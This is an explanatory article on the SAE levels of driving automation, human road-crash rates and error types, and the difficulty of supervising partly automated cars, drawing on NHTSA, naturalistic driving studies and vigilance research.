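# Human driver limits and how much control vehicles can be trusted with

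## Levels of automation and the measure of road risk

Driving automation is technology that does some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. The simplest kind holds a set gap to the car ahead. The most advanced kind now carries paying passengers through several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Many cars on sale fall between these two and share the driving with a person. Some steer while the person watches the road, and a few have let the person look away until an alert sounds. Judging how far to trust such cars requires a clear account of who is responsible for what at each moment and a measure of how dangerous ordinary human driving is.

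### One trip, four ways of dividing the work

A commuter travels twelve miles to work by car, through residential streets, along a crowded motorway and then across the city centre. Halfway along the motorway, a lorry throws up mud that blocks the camera behind her windscreen. What she has to do depends on how she and the car were dividing the driving.

With no automation, the driver is already steering, braking and watching the road. When the camera is blocked, a warning light comes on and she may lose emergency braking that relies on the camera. She turns on the wipers and keeps driving.

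With partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. The driver is responsible the whole time, even if the car allows hands-off driving. Without a working camera, the system may lose the lane markings, and the driver has to correct the steering at once. A driver at this level must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the trade association of carmakers in the United States.

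With conditional automation (Level 3), the car has been doing all of the driving in slow traffic while she answers email. When the camera fails, the car issues a take-over request, a signal that she must resume driving. She has seconds to put down the phone, look up, work out what is happening and take the wheel. She may not sleep or move to the back seat while the car drives, because she must be ready to act on a request.

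In driverless operation (Level 4) she is a passenger. Without the camera, the car must either keep driving with its other sensors or pull over and stop. If it stops, she will be late for work, but her safety does not depend on anything she does.

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the field, sorts trips in much the same way, by when a person must drive. On some trips the person must drive throughout, including those with partial automation, even though the car steers. On others, which use conditional automation (Level 3), the person will need to drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety". On a third kind of trip, the person will need to drive if prompted in order to reach the destination. For example, a driverless car that works only within one city might prompt the person at the city limits. Ignoring that prompt leaves the passenger stranded,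 whereas ignoring a Level 3 prompt can cause a crash.

### The driving task, the operational design domain and the duty to act on failure

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. SAE International is a professional body that writes technical standards for vehicles.

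The driving task, which SAE calls the "dynamic driving task", is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. Watching includes responding, as when a driver notices a cyclist, judges where the cyclist is heading and slows down. The task excludes what SAE calls the strategic side of driving, which is deciding whether, when and where to travel, so a passenger who only types in an address does none of the driving task.

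The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. One system's domain might be motorways in dry daylight at low speed, and another's might be all the streets of a city at any hour. The manufacturer sets the domain. The system should perform as designed within it, but the manufacturer doesn't promise this in other conditions, and the system should not drive in them.

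Someone or something also has to act when the system cannot continue, a duty engineers call the fallback. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition, names two events that trigger it, either a failure that affects the system's driving or departure from the operational design domain. In our commuter's case, mud on the camera is an example of the first, and the end of the traffic jam could be an example of the second. The acceptable responses are for a person to take over the driving task or for the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state.

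The same edition treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, and Level 3 exists because a system may have the first without the second. A car may be fully able to drive itself along a motorway, for example, but unable to cope with losing a sensor there. However, the 2021 revision recognised that a Level 3 system may perform some of the fallback automatically, as the trade magazine Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* noted at the time. A Level 3 car might brake to a halt if the driver never responds, but the driver still has a duty to respond.

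### The six SAE levels

SAE numbers its levels from 0 to 5. The table shows the division of duties at each level while the system is on, with an example where one exists.

| Level and SAE name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Acting on a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Human | Human | Human | A car whose only aid is automatic emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | Car does one, human does the other | Human | Human | Toyota's Dynamic Radar Cruise Control |
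| 2, partial driving automation | Car | Human | Human | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3, conditional driving automation | Car | Car | Human, on request | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
| 4, high driving automation | Car | Car | Car | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5, full driving automation | Car | Car | Car, with no limits of domain | None |

Automatic emergency braking counts as Level 0 because it intervenes for only a second or two, and the higher levels cover only systems that drive "on a sustained basis". Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic, in Germany in 2022, though carmakers have since retreated from Level 3. No company sells a Level 5 car, which would have to drive itself wherever and whenever a competent person could.

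The levels describe features, as Newly Possible points out, and a vehicle may have several. The commuter's car could be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 ten minutes later in the car park, when she has switched the system off. "A Level 2 car" is shorthand for a car whose most automated feature is Level 2.

SAE International bases a level on how the system and its user divide the driving task and the fallback, and the manufacturer decides which level a system has. Crash rates and test scores play no part, so a higher level does not mean that a system is safer or more capable. Tesla's Level 2 system attempts city junctions, which Drive Pilot, at Level 3, does not. A badly built Level 4 shuttle could crash more often than a careful person driving a car with no automation, and it would still be at Level 4. The level determines who is responsible for what. For example, looking at a phone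 for a minute is a neglect of the driver's duty at Level 2 but is allowed at Level 3.

The steps between levels are also unequal. From Level 1 to Level 2, the car takes over more of the handling, but the person's main duty is still to watch the road. From Level 2 to Level 3, that duty passes to the car. From Level 3 to Level 4, the car also takes on the fallback, and the person no longer needs to be awake, sober or able to drive.

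### How often people die on the road

The levels don't measure safety, so judging it requires crash records. Raw counts are a poor guide because more driving brings more crashes, so statisticians divide them by distance. The usual unit is the vehicle mile, which is one vehicle travelling one mile, however many people are inside. Because deaths are rare, statisticians usually state them per 100 million vehicle miles, while crashes of all kinds are easier to read per million.

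The United States had an estimated 1.10 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, the latest full year with a figure. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 36,640 people died that year, down from 39,254 in 2024, when the rate was 1.19. Only 2014, at 1.08, had a lower rate than 2025.

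NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a press release of November 2026, gives a newer, lower rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, with 16,750 deaths. That rate should not stand in for a full year, since the 2025 rate rose from 1.05 in the first half to 1.15 in the second. Until data for the rest of 2026 are available, 1.10 remains the better benchmark.

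A rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles means one death for every 91 million miles of driving. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* lists 309 million registered vehicles, which covered about 3.29 trillion miles, or roughly 10,600 miles each in the year. At that pace, a single vehicle would take around 8,500 years to cover 91 million miles. Someone who drove 10,600 miles a year for sixty years would cover less than one per cent of that distance.

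A driver may care more about the chance of being in a fatal crash at all, which is somewhat higher because many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle. NHTSA counted about 55,600 vehicles in the 36,297 fatal crashes of 2024, or one for every 59 million miles driven. At the average driver's mileage, that distance would take about 5,600 years. By either measure, nearly every driver should expect a lifetime without a serious crash. Such a record is weak evidence of whether a driver is better or worse than average, and a few thousand trouble-free miles in an automated car are even weaker evidence of the car's safety.

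Great Britain has less than half as many road deaths per mile as the United States. The Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2025* put traffic at 342.6 billion vehicle miles. The department's final count of deaths for the year was 1,538, according to the transport research company TRL (2026), slightly below the 1,556 in the department's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, provisional results*. Either count gives about 4.5 deaths per billion vehicle miles. In American units that is 0.45 per 100 million, or about one death for every 220 million miles.

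Differences within a country can be just as large. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 Rhode Island had 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles and New Mexico had 1.59. The type of vehicle matters even more. In 2024, motorcycles had 28 rider deaths per 100 million miles, while passenger cars had 1.05 occupant deaths. The death rate for "the human driver" is therefore an average over very different people, vehicles and roads. An automated fleet of well-maintained cars that runs only in certain cities should be compared with people driving similar vehicles in the same places.

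Counting rules also affect the figures. NHTSA counts a death only if it occurs within 30 days of the crash. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit organisation, allows a year, and its total for 2024 was 42,789, about 3,500 more than NHTSA's. For the first half of 2026, its *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a death rate of 1.12, compared with NHTSA's 1.02. Comparing human drivers under one body's rules with automated vehicles under the other's could therefore show a difference of about a tenth where none exists.

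### Crashes that the police never hear about

Deaths are the most reliable outcome to count, but they are too rare to show quickly whether a new fleet is safe. If deaths occur at random at the US average rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, the chance that a fleet covers *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*), where *r* is the rate per mile. That chance drops to 5 per cent at about 272 million miles. A fleet would have to go that far without a death before its operator could say, with the customary 95 per cent confidence, that it was safer than average. The driverless taxi company Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle by the end of June 2026, after years of operation.

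Researchers therefore turn to less severe crashes, which are frequent enough to compare. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) lists 6.18 million police-reported crashes that year, of which 1.68 million caused injury but no death. But many drivers who scrape a bumper don't report it to the police. The National Safety Council estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes, including unreported ones.

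| United States, 2024 | Number | Per million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 39,254 | 0.012 |
| Police-reported injury crashes | 1.68 million | 0.5 |
| All police-reported crashes | 6.18 million | 1.9 |
| All crashes, reported or not (National Safety Council estimate) | 13.1 million | 4.0 |

The human crash rate can be 1.9 or 4.0 per million miles, depending on what counts as a crash. It also depends on whether one counts crashes or the vehicles in them. The 6.18 million police-reported crashes involved 10.9 million vehicles, or 3.3 vehicles per million miles, and the vehicle count is fairer to compare with a single fleet's record.

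NHTSA estimates, in figures Waymo cites, that police never hear of 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 32 per cent of crashes with injuries. The agency drew on consumer surveys and observation inside cars, among other methods, according to a notice from the Colorado Department of Transportation. If those shares are right, there are two and a half damage-only crashes for every one reported to police, and about one and a half injury crashes for every one reported. Applying these ratios to the police counts for 2024 gives about 13.7 million crashes in all, close to the Council's figure. The shares are national averages, though, and reporting habits may vary from city to city.

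Britain has the same problem. Its overall casualty rate has fallen over the past decade, but the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* could not establish whether fewer people were being hurt or reporting had changed. Non-fatal injuries to cyclists are among the most likely to go unrecorded because cyclists do not have to tell the police about a collision, as the cycling news site road.cc explained.

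Operators of driverless fleets in the United States face a stricter rule. They must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury, including knocks too slight for a human driver to report. Comparing these reports with police reports of human crashes would make driverless cars look worse than they are. The distortion shrinks as crashes get more severe, because a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag is more likely to be recorded. The more careful comparisons therefore focus on serious crashes, even though there are fewer of them.

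On average, one person dies for every 91 million miles driven on American roads, mostly by people who still do the steering, watching and reacting themselves. Which of these tasks can safely move to the car, and under what conditions?

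## How human drivers make the errors that lead to crashes

Automating part of the driving task can remove only the errors people make in that part, so it matters where in the task they make them. Suppose our commuter is doing all the driving herself at 70 mph on the motorway, and the traffic ahead has stopped. Whether she hits the last car in the queue depends on how quickly she notices it, works out what it is doing, chooses a response and brakes, and on how far her own car travels in that time.

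### From seeing a hazard to stopping

A driver approaching a stopped car first has to see it. Her vision is sharp only in a small patch at the centre of her gaze, so she builds a picture of the road by moving her eyes. If the car comes into view while she is looking at a phone, she will probably miss it until she looks up.

A driver can take longer to recognise a stopped car as a hazard than to see it. From 200 metres away, a car 1.8 metres wide spans about half a degree of the driver's view, roughly the width of a full moon. At 70 mph, the image takes 3.2 seconds to double in width, by which time the driver is only 100 metres away. For much of that time, a stopped car looks a lot like a moving one unless its hazard lights are flashing.

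Next she decides whether to brake, change lanes or lift her foot off the accelerator. Her choice depends partly on guesses about what the drivers beside and behind her will do. If she brakes, she moves her foot to the pedal and presses it, and the car begins to slow.

A standard formula gives the distance the car covers during all of this:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the reaction time between the hazard coming into view and the start of braking, and *a* is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. The car travels a distance of *vt* before braking starts and v²/(2a) while braking.

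If an alert driver who is not expecting trouble reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly on a dry road, at 6.5 metres per second squared, she needs 122 metres to stop from 70 mph (31.3 metres per second). She covers 31.3 × 1.5 = 47 metres before braking and 31.3² ÷ (2 × 6.5) = 75 metres while braking. If she looks away for two seconds just as a stopped car comes into view, she travels another 63 metres before she starts to react, and needs 185 metres to stop.

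| Driver | Before braking | While braking | Total | Speed at 122 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, 70 mph | 47 m | 75 m | 122 m | 0 mph |
| Looks away for two seconds, 70 mph | 110 m | 75 m | 185 m | 64 mph |
| Alert, 80 mph | 54 m | 98 m | 152 m | 44 mph |
| Alert, 70 mph, wet road that halves the braking rate | 47 m | 151 m | 198 m | 49 mph |

The last column shows how fast each car would hit an obstacle that the alert driver at 70 mph could only just avoid. A driver who looks away for two seconds starts braking 13 metres from the obstacle and hits it at nearly full speed. An alert driver at 80 mph would hit it at 44 mph, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

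### The 94 per cent figure

The best-known evidence on where drivers fail comes from the US *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), NHTSA's report to Congress. Between July 2005 and December 2007, NHTSA's researchers followed police and ambulance radio and tried to reach crashes before anyone cleared the scene, so that they could interview drivers while memories were fresh. The survey included only crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, involved an ambulance call, and damaged a car or other light vehicle badly enough that it needed a tow.

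The researchers treated each crash as a chain of events. The critical event, such as a car drifting over a lane line, came near the end of the chain and made the collision unavoidable. The critical reason was the immediate reason for that event, and often the last failure in the chain. The researchers normally recorded one critical reason per crash and assigned it to a driver, a vehicle or the environment.

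NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) covers 5,470 crashes, representing about 2.19 million nationwide, and assigns the critical reason to a driver in 94 per cent of them. Vehicles and the environment each accounted for about 2 per cent, and the reason was unknown in the remaining 2 per cent. The next table breaks down the crashes assigned to drivers. Its examples come from the 2008 report, whose totals differ from the 2015 figures by a percentage point or less.

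| Kind of error | Share of driver-assigned crashes | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Poor lookout (20%), distraction inside the car (11%) |
| Decision | 33% | Too fast for the conditions (8%), too fast for a curve (5%), false assumption about another road user (5%) |
| Performance | 11% | Overcorrecting (5%), poor steering control (5%) |
| Non-performance | 7% | Falling asleep (3%), heart attack or other physical impairment (2%) |
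| Other | 8% | |

These figures are shares of the 94 per cent of crashes assigned to drivers, so recognition errors account for about 39 per cent of all the crashes. In roughly three-quarters of the driver-assigned crashes, the critical reason was something the driver failed to notice or chose to do. In one in nine, it was clumsy handling of the car.

The Indiana Tri-Level Study, which Treat and colleagues published in 1979, had produced a very similar main figure. They investigated crashes in one part of Indiana at three levels of detail, from police records up to reconstruction by a team of specialists. The specialists judged human factors to be a definite or probable cause in about 93 per cent of the crashes they examined, the road and surroundings in about a third, and vehicle faults in about an eighth.

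Those shares add up to far more than 100 per cent because Treat and colleagues could name several causes for one crash, whereas NHTSA's researchers normally named only the last failure. The similarity between 93 and 94 per cent is therefore partly a coincidence. The environment's share is about a third in the Indiana study and 2 per cent in NHTSA's, and most of that difference probably comes from how causes were counted rather than from better roads. NHTSA also considered the Indiana results seriously outdated by 2008, and noted that the study covered one small area and did not use a statistical sample.

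### Why the last failure is not the cause

NHTSA warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". In one case from its 2008 report, a woman in a pickup truck was overtaking a minivan in the rain, on a curving highway that was narrowing from four lanes to three. She lost control, hit a concrete barrier and bounced back into the minivan. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, less than a millimetre. The researchers listed the tyres and the wet road as associated factors, but recorded the critical reason as driving too fast for the conditions. The crash therefore counts towards the 94 per cent, although better tyres might have prevented it at the same speed.

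In another case, leaves completely covered a stop sign, and a driver who had looked for one drove into the side of another car. The researchers attributed that crash to the road, but they might well have recorded a recognition error by the driver if the leaves had covered only half the sign.

People still quote the figure as a measure of blame. One resident cited it in written testimony to Maine's legislature to argue against vehicle safety inspections. The survey is weak evidence for that argument because its researchers inferred vehicle faults mainly from what they could see on the outside, such as worn tyres, and could have missed problems inside the brakes or steering.

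Supporters of the Safe System approach to road safety, which has roots in Swedish and Dutch policy of the 1990s, object more broadly that people will always make mistakes and that the human body can withstand only so much force. They argue that those who design roads and set speed limits should therefore make sure that an ordinary mistake does not kill anyone. A driver who misjudges a gap at a crossroads may hit another car side-on at 50 mph, whereas the same mistake at a roundabout is more likely to end in a glancing blow at low speed. In NHTSA's survey, about 36 per cent of the vehicles with a critical reason were turning or crossing at a junction, so junction design could affect many of the crashes that the researchers attributed to drivers.

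Most crash sequences end with something a driver did or failed to do, so driver behaviour is a practical place to intervene. NHTSA ran the survey to help engineers develop and assess crash avoidance technology. Automatic braking and lane-departure warnings work in the last seconds before a crash, so their designers need to know about the last failure. Rebuilding junctions is also slow, and a drunk or speeding driver can crash on a well-designed road.

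Both sides can accept the 94 per cent figure, which describes how crashes end but doesn't estimate how many would remain if roads, speeds or vehicles changed. Great Britain has less than half as many road deaths per mile as the United States. Drivers' reflexes surely don't differ enough to explain that gap, so much of it must come from roads, speeds, vehicles, and the laws and habits that shape behaviour. Replacing drivers wouldn't necessarily remove 94 per cent of crashes, because an automated system can also fail to see a hazard or choose badly.

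### What cameras inside cars recorded

Interviews after a crash depend on what drivers remember and are willing to admit. Researchers at Virginia Tech therefore used naturalistic driving research, putting cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars to record everyday driving. Their 100-Car study followed 241 drivers over about 2 million miles, mostly around Washington, D.C. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) lists 82 crashes, including low-speed bumps against kerbs, and 761 near-crashes, in which only a rapid, severe manoeuvre prevented a collision. Police reports existed for only 15 of the 82 crashes.

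In nearly 80 per cent of the crashes, the driver had been inattentive in the three seconds before the trouble began. We can infer little about risk from that percentage alone, because inattention is so common. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) also examined 20,000 six-second clips of ordinary driving, and drivers were doing something unrelated to driving in 54 per cent of them.

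The usual measure of risk in these studies is the odds ratio, which compares how common a behaviour is before crashes with how common it is in ordinary driving. Suppose drivers are on the phone in 20 of 100 crash clips and in 10 of 100 ordinary clips. The odds of phone use are 20 to 80 in the crash clips and 10 to 90 in the ordinary ones, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. Because crashes are rare, this means the risk of crashing is a little more than twice as high when drivers are on the phone as when they are not.

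Eighty-two crashes are too few for much analysis of this kind, so Klauer and colleagues pooled them with near-crashes, reasoning that the cars moved similarly in both. The larger sample makes the estimates more precise, but SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, cautions that including near-crashes may bias the results. In many near-crashes the driver looked up and reacted in time, which drivers who crashed may have failed to do.

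With that caveat, looking away from the road for more than two seconds in total at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Shorter glances did not raise the risk significantly, and checking mirrors and other traffic was associated with a lower risk than normal driving, with an odds ratio of 0.45. Dialling a hand-held phone had an odds ratio of 2.8. Talking on one had an odds ratio of 1.3, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Klauer and colleagues still attributed the same share of crashes and near-crashes, 3.6 per cent, to dialling as to talking, because drivers spent far more time talking.

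The later naturalistic driving study of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) recorded enough crashes for researchers to analyse them without including near-crashes. Dingus's *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results* reports that it covered 3,542 drivers, 32.5 million miles and more than 1,600 crashes. In 2016 Dingus and colleagues compared 905 of the crashes, all involving injury or property damage, with clips of alert, attentive and sober driving. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) reports that they found error, impairment, fatigue or distraction in nearly 90 per cent of the crashes. Driving well above the speed limit multiplied the risk of a crash by about 13.

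The odds ratios for hand-held phones were 12.2 for dialling, 6.1 for texting and 2.2 for talking. But the analysis did not adjust for other differences between the clips. People who text at the wheel may also speed more or drive more in heavy traffic, in which case some of the danger attributed to the phone would come from speed or traffic.

*Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) compared drivers with themselves by matching 566 SHRP 2 crashes to 1,749 clips of the same drivers at a similar time of day, in similar weather and at a similar speed. The odds ratio for texting fell to 2.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 4.6. For rear-end crashes, handling a phone in any way had an odds ratio of 7.8, but the interval ran from 1.7 to 37. Texting clearly raises the risk of a crash, but a doubling is better supported than a sixfold increase.

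The evidence on talking on the phone is more contested. Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997), as reviewed by Owens and colleagues, compared drivers' phone records just before a crash with those from the same period on the previous day, and estimated that talking raised the risk of a crash about fourfold. Owens and colleagues' own study found an odds ratio of 1.2 for hand-held conversation, but this estimate was too imprecise to show whether it raised or lowered crash risk.

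Young (2017), in *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, argues that two biases inflated the 2016 estimate. Many of the drivers who were talking were also doing something else distracting, while the drivers in the comparison group were only driving. The crash clips also included driving errors, such as running a stop sign, that might have caused the crash without the phone. After Young removed both biases, the odds ratio for talking fell below 1.

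The first correction is persuasive, but the second may exclude too much. If a conversation leads a driver to miss a stop sign, excluding every clip with a missed stop sign also excludes the harm the conversation caused. Young's result is good reason to doubt that talking doubles the risk, but weaker reason to think talking makes driving safer.

Banning a dangerous behaviour may not prevent many crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found that bans on phone use and texting reduced phone use but not crashes, according to its *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction*. Drivers who put down the phone may turn to another distraction.

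### Alcohol, fatigue and looking without seeing

Alcohol impairs every step between seeing a hazard and braking, and it makes people more willing to take risks. NHTSA usually estimates that a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent, the legal limit in nearly every American state, is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one. At 0.15 per cent, the driver is at least twelve times as likely to crash.

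Cameras are a poor way to study drunk driving, since they cannot measure blood alcohol and the volunteers know they are being filmed. In the SHRP 2 records that Young tabulated, the driver showed signs of impairment from causes such as alcohol, drugs or drowsiness in 58 of 834 crashes and in 381 of 19,998 clips of ordinary driving. Those counts give an odds ratio of about 3.8, which does not separate drunk drivers from sleepy ones. NHTSA's crash survey left out the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk and sleepy driving are especially common.

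Fatigue slows a driver's reactions and, at worst, stops them altogether. At 70 mph, a driver who nods off for three seconds travels 94 metres. Klauer and colleagues found that drowsiness raised the risk of a crash or near-crash four to six times. In the SHRP 2 data, Dingus measured drowsiness by how much of the time the driver's eyelids were at least 80 per cent closed, and found a smaller odds ratio of 2.8. Fatigued drivers also handle the car worse. In NHTSA's survey, 23 per cent of them made a performance error such as overcorrecting, compared with 11 per cent of drivers who were not fatigued.

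Official crash databases probably miss most fatigue-related crashes. Fatigue contributed to 12 per cent of crashes in the 100-Car study, according to Virginia Tech (2005), while most estimates from databases were between 2 and 4 per cent. No roadside test for tiredness is comparable to the breath test for alcohol, and drivers who have just crashed may not know, or want to admit, that they were nodding off.

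A driver can also look straight at a hazard and fail to notice it. For example, a driver waiting to turn may glance along the road, expecting to see cars, and overlook a motorcycle. NHTSA's researchers recorded such cases under "inadequate surveillance", the largest category of driver error in their survey, at 20 per cent. However, that category also includes drivers who never looked, so we can't tell from it how often drivers look without seeing.

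Conversation may contribute to the problem by narrowing where drivers look. In one experiment that Owens and colleagues describe, drivers who did maths problems on a hands-free phone stared ahead more and scanned their surroundings less. But in the SHRP 2 recordings, Dingus found very few crashes in which a driver was looking forward and reacted late or not at all, and only 2 of the 905 crashes involved a hands-free phone. This suggests that looking away from the road causes more crashes than a wandering mind does. The evidence is weaker for junctions, because a camera can record where a driver looks but not what the driver notices.

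### How many crashes better perception would prevent

In 2020, IIHS researchers tried to estimate how many crashes automated cars would prevent solely because they cannot be drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. They reviewed the files of more than 5,000 crashes in NHTSA's survey and sorted the drivers' errors into five groups: perception, prediction, decision-making, vehicle control and incapacitation, which covered alcohol, drugs, medical emergencies and sleep.

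IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) concludes that about a third of crashes would disappear if every vehicle were self-driving and had sensors that never failed. These cars would avoid crashes that resulted only from errors of perception, which made up 23 per cent of the total, and those that involved an incapacitated driver, another 10 per cent. The rest might still happen if the cars predicted, decided and manoeuvred as people do. Speeding, illegal manoeuvres and other errors of planning and deciding played a part in about 40 per cent of all the crashes studied.

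The institute gives the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. The car's automated system at first struggled to identify her. Once it had, it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car and did not make the right manoeuvre to avoid her.

PAVE (2020), a coalition that includes companies developing automated vehicles, objected to the study on the day it came out. It argued that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws and do not intend to let passengers override that. The institute's data linked those behaviours to 38 per cent of crashes, and adding those crashes would raise the preventable share to 72 per cent.

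The two sides disagree about how companies will design their cars, and the crash files cannot settle that. The institute's estimate is a useful warning that better sensors alone are not enough, but a poor forecast for a car that keeps to the speed limit. PAVE's figure assumes that the cars would make no new kinds of error. Both figures may understate the benefit of a driver who is never drunk or asleep, because the survey did not cover the early hours of the morning. Neither is an estimate of deaths prevented, although PAVE's statement describes the institute's figure as one.

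Driverless cars have since done better than the institute's estimate of a one-third reduction in crashes. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That result comes from one company's cars sharing the road with human drivers, so it doesn't directly test the institute's estimate, which assumes every car is automated.

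### What human drivers do well

Crash studies give a skewed picture of driving because they start from failures. Deaths are rare relative to the distance people drive, and drivers often recover from dangerous situations. The 100-Car study recorded about nine near-crashes for every crash. In some of these, the other driver may have prevented the collision, but either way a person reacted in time.

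People are also good at judging when they can safely divide their attention. Talking on the phone makes people drive worse in simulators, yet the road studies that SWOV reviewed found no significant increase in crashes. One likely explanation is that experimenters tell people in a simulator when to make a call, while drivers on the road choose when to call. For example, they use their phones more when waiting at traffic lights and less in complicated traffic.

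Drivers also anticipate. Someone who sees a ball roll out between parked cars will slow down before any child appears. A driver can guess from a pedestrian's glance whether he or she is about to step off the kerb, or understand a police officer who is waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. Although the driver may never have met that exact situation, he or she can work out what to do from a general understanding of how people behave.

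Drivers vary greatly in these abilities. Klauer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between how often people were inattentive in ordinary driving and how often they had crashes or near-crashes involving inattention. The drivers with many such events were also younger and less experienced, on average. An automated car that is safer than the average driver may therefore be no safer than a careful, experienced driver who is sober and awake.

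## How well people supervise a car that drives itself

Partial automation (Level 2) takes over steering and speed, which people usually handle well, but relies on them to watch the road, where they are weaker. In NHTSA's crash survey, far more driver errors were failures to notice something than poor handling of the car. The car also monitors the road with sensors and often responds to things the driver has missed. When the sensors fail, safety depends on a driver who may not have had to intervene for the past half-hour.

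### Why watching is harder than driving

To supervise a car that has been steering itself along the motorway for forty minutes, a commuter has to keep looking at the road, notice when something is wrong, realise that the car will not deal with it, and act in time. This becomes harder the longer the car drives well.

Psychologists began to study this kind of watching during the Second World War. British radar observers flying over the Bay of Biscay were missing more and more German submarines as their patrols went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In experiments published in 1948, he had people watch a plain clock face for two hours while its pointer moved in small, regular steps. Twelve times every half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the participants had to report each jump.

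*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, describes an experiment in which observers' accuracy at detecting signals fell by about 10 per cent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. Later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. At least half of the loss usually comes in the first 15 minutes. People also miss more signals when signals are rare, and those who start with rare signals still do worse after signals become common.

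Telling people to concentrate doesn't seem to help. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth found no effect from urging his observers to be especially attentive, while a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance. A warning in the owner's manual to stay alert is therefore unlikely to help much.

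Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may become more reluctant to report one when unsure. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to two experiments from 1963 that reached opposite conclusions. They also consider the simpler possibility that people stop paying attention for a while because they are daydreaming or looking elsewhere.

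Growing reluctance can be quite rational. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, gives a threshold for responding:

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here *p* is the probability that any given event is a real signal. The observer should respond only if the evidence is at least β times as likely with a signal as without one. If signals become a hundred times rarer, β rises about a hundredfold. Braking unnecessarily is far less harmful than hitting a lorry, so a driver's threshold should stay low. But she must estimate *p* from experience, and after thousands of miles in which the car has always braked, she may think the chance of a failure is close to zero.

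Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote *Ironies of Automation* (1983) mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. She also argued that operators who only watch lose their skills from lack of practice, although they will need those skills most when something has gone wrong.

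Operators also lose their picture of what is happening. Bainbridge noted that some operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver builds a similar picture by driving. She knows that a van is closing from behind, the next lane is clear and the road feels slippery. If her mind wanders for ten seconds at 70 mph, she travels 313 metres, and much of that knowledge is out of date.

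Automation can also hide a failure as it develops. For example, a car may steer against a strengthening crosswind until it reaches the limit of its steering force, while the driver feels nothing unusual. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously".

Some of her argument applies less well to cars. She wrote that nobody can keep effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. That is a much stronger claim than the 10 per cent decline in Mackworth's experiments supports, and a motorway gives people more to look at than a blank clock. She also pointed out that a plant operator cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them, whereas a driver can at least see that the car is heading for a stationary lorry.

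The driver cannot see whether the car is about to brake. Suppose it normally slows for stopped traffic at 4 metres per second squared. From 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), it has to start braking 31.3² ÷ (2 × 4) = 122 metres away. An alert driver needs the same distance to react and stop, even if she brakes much harder than the car would. If she waits to see whether the car brakes, she has no margin left by the time she knows.

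In automation research, complacency means monitoring a system less than its reliability justifies, which leads to overreliance. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that it arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not eliminate it.

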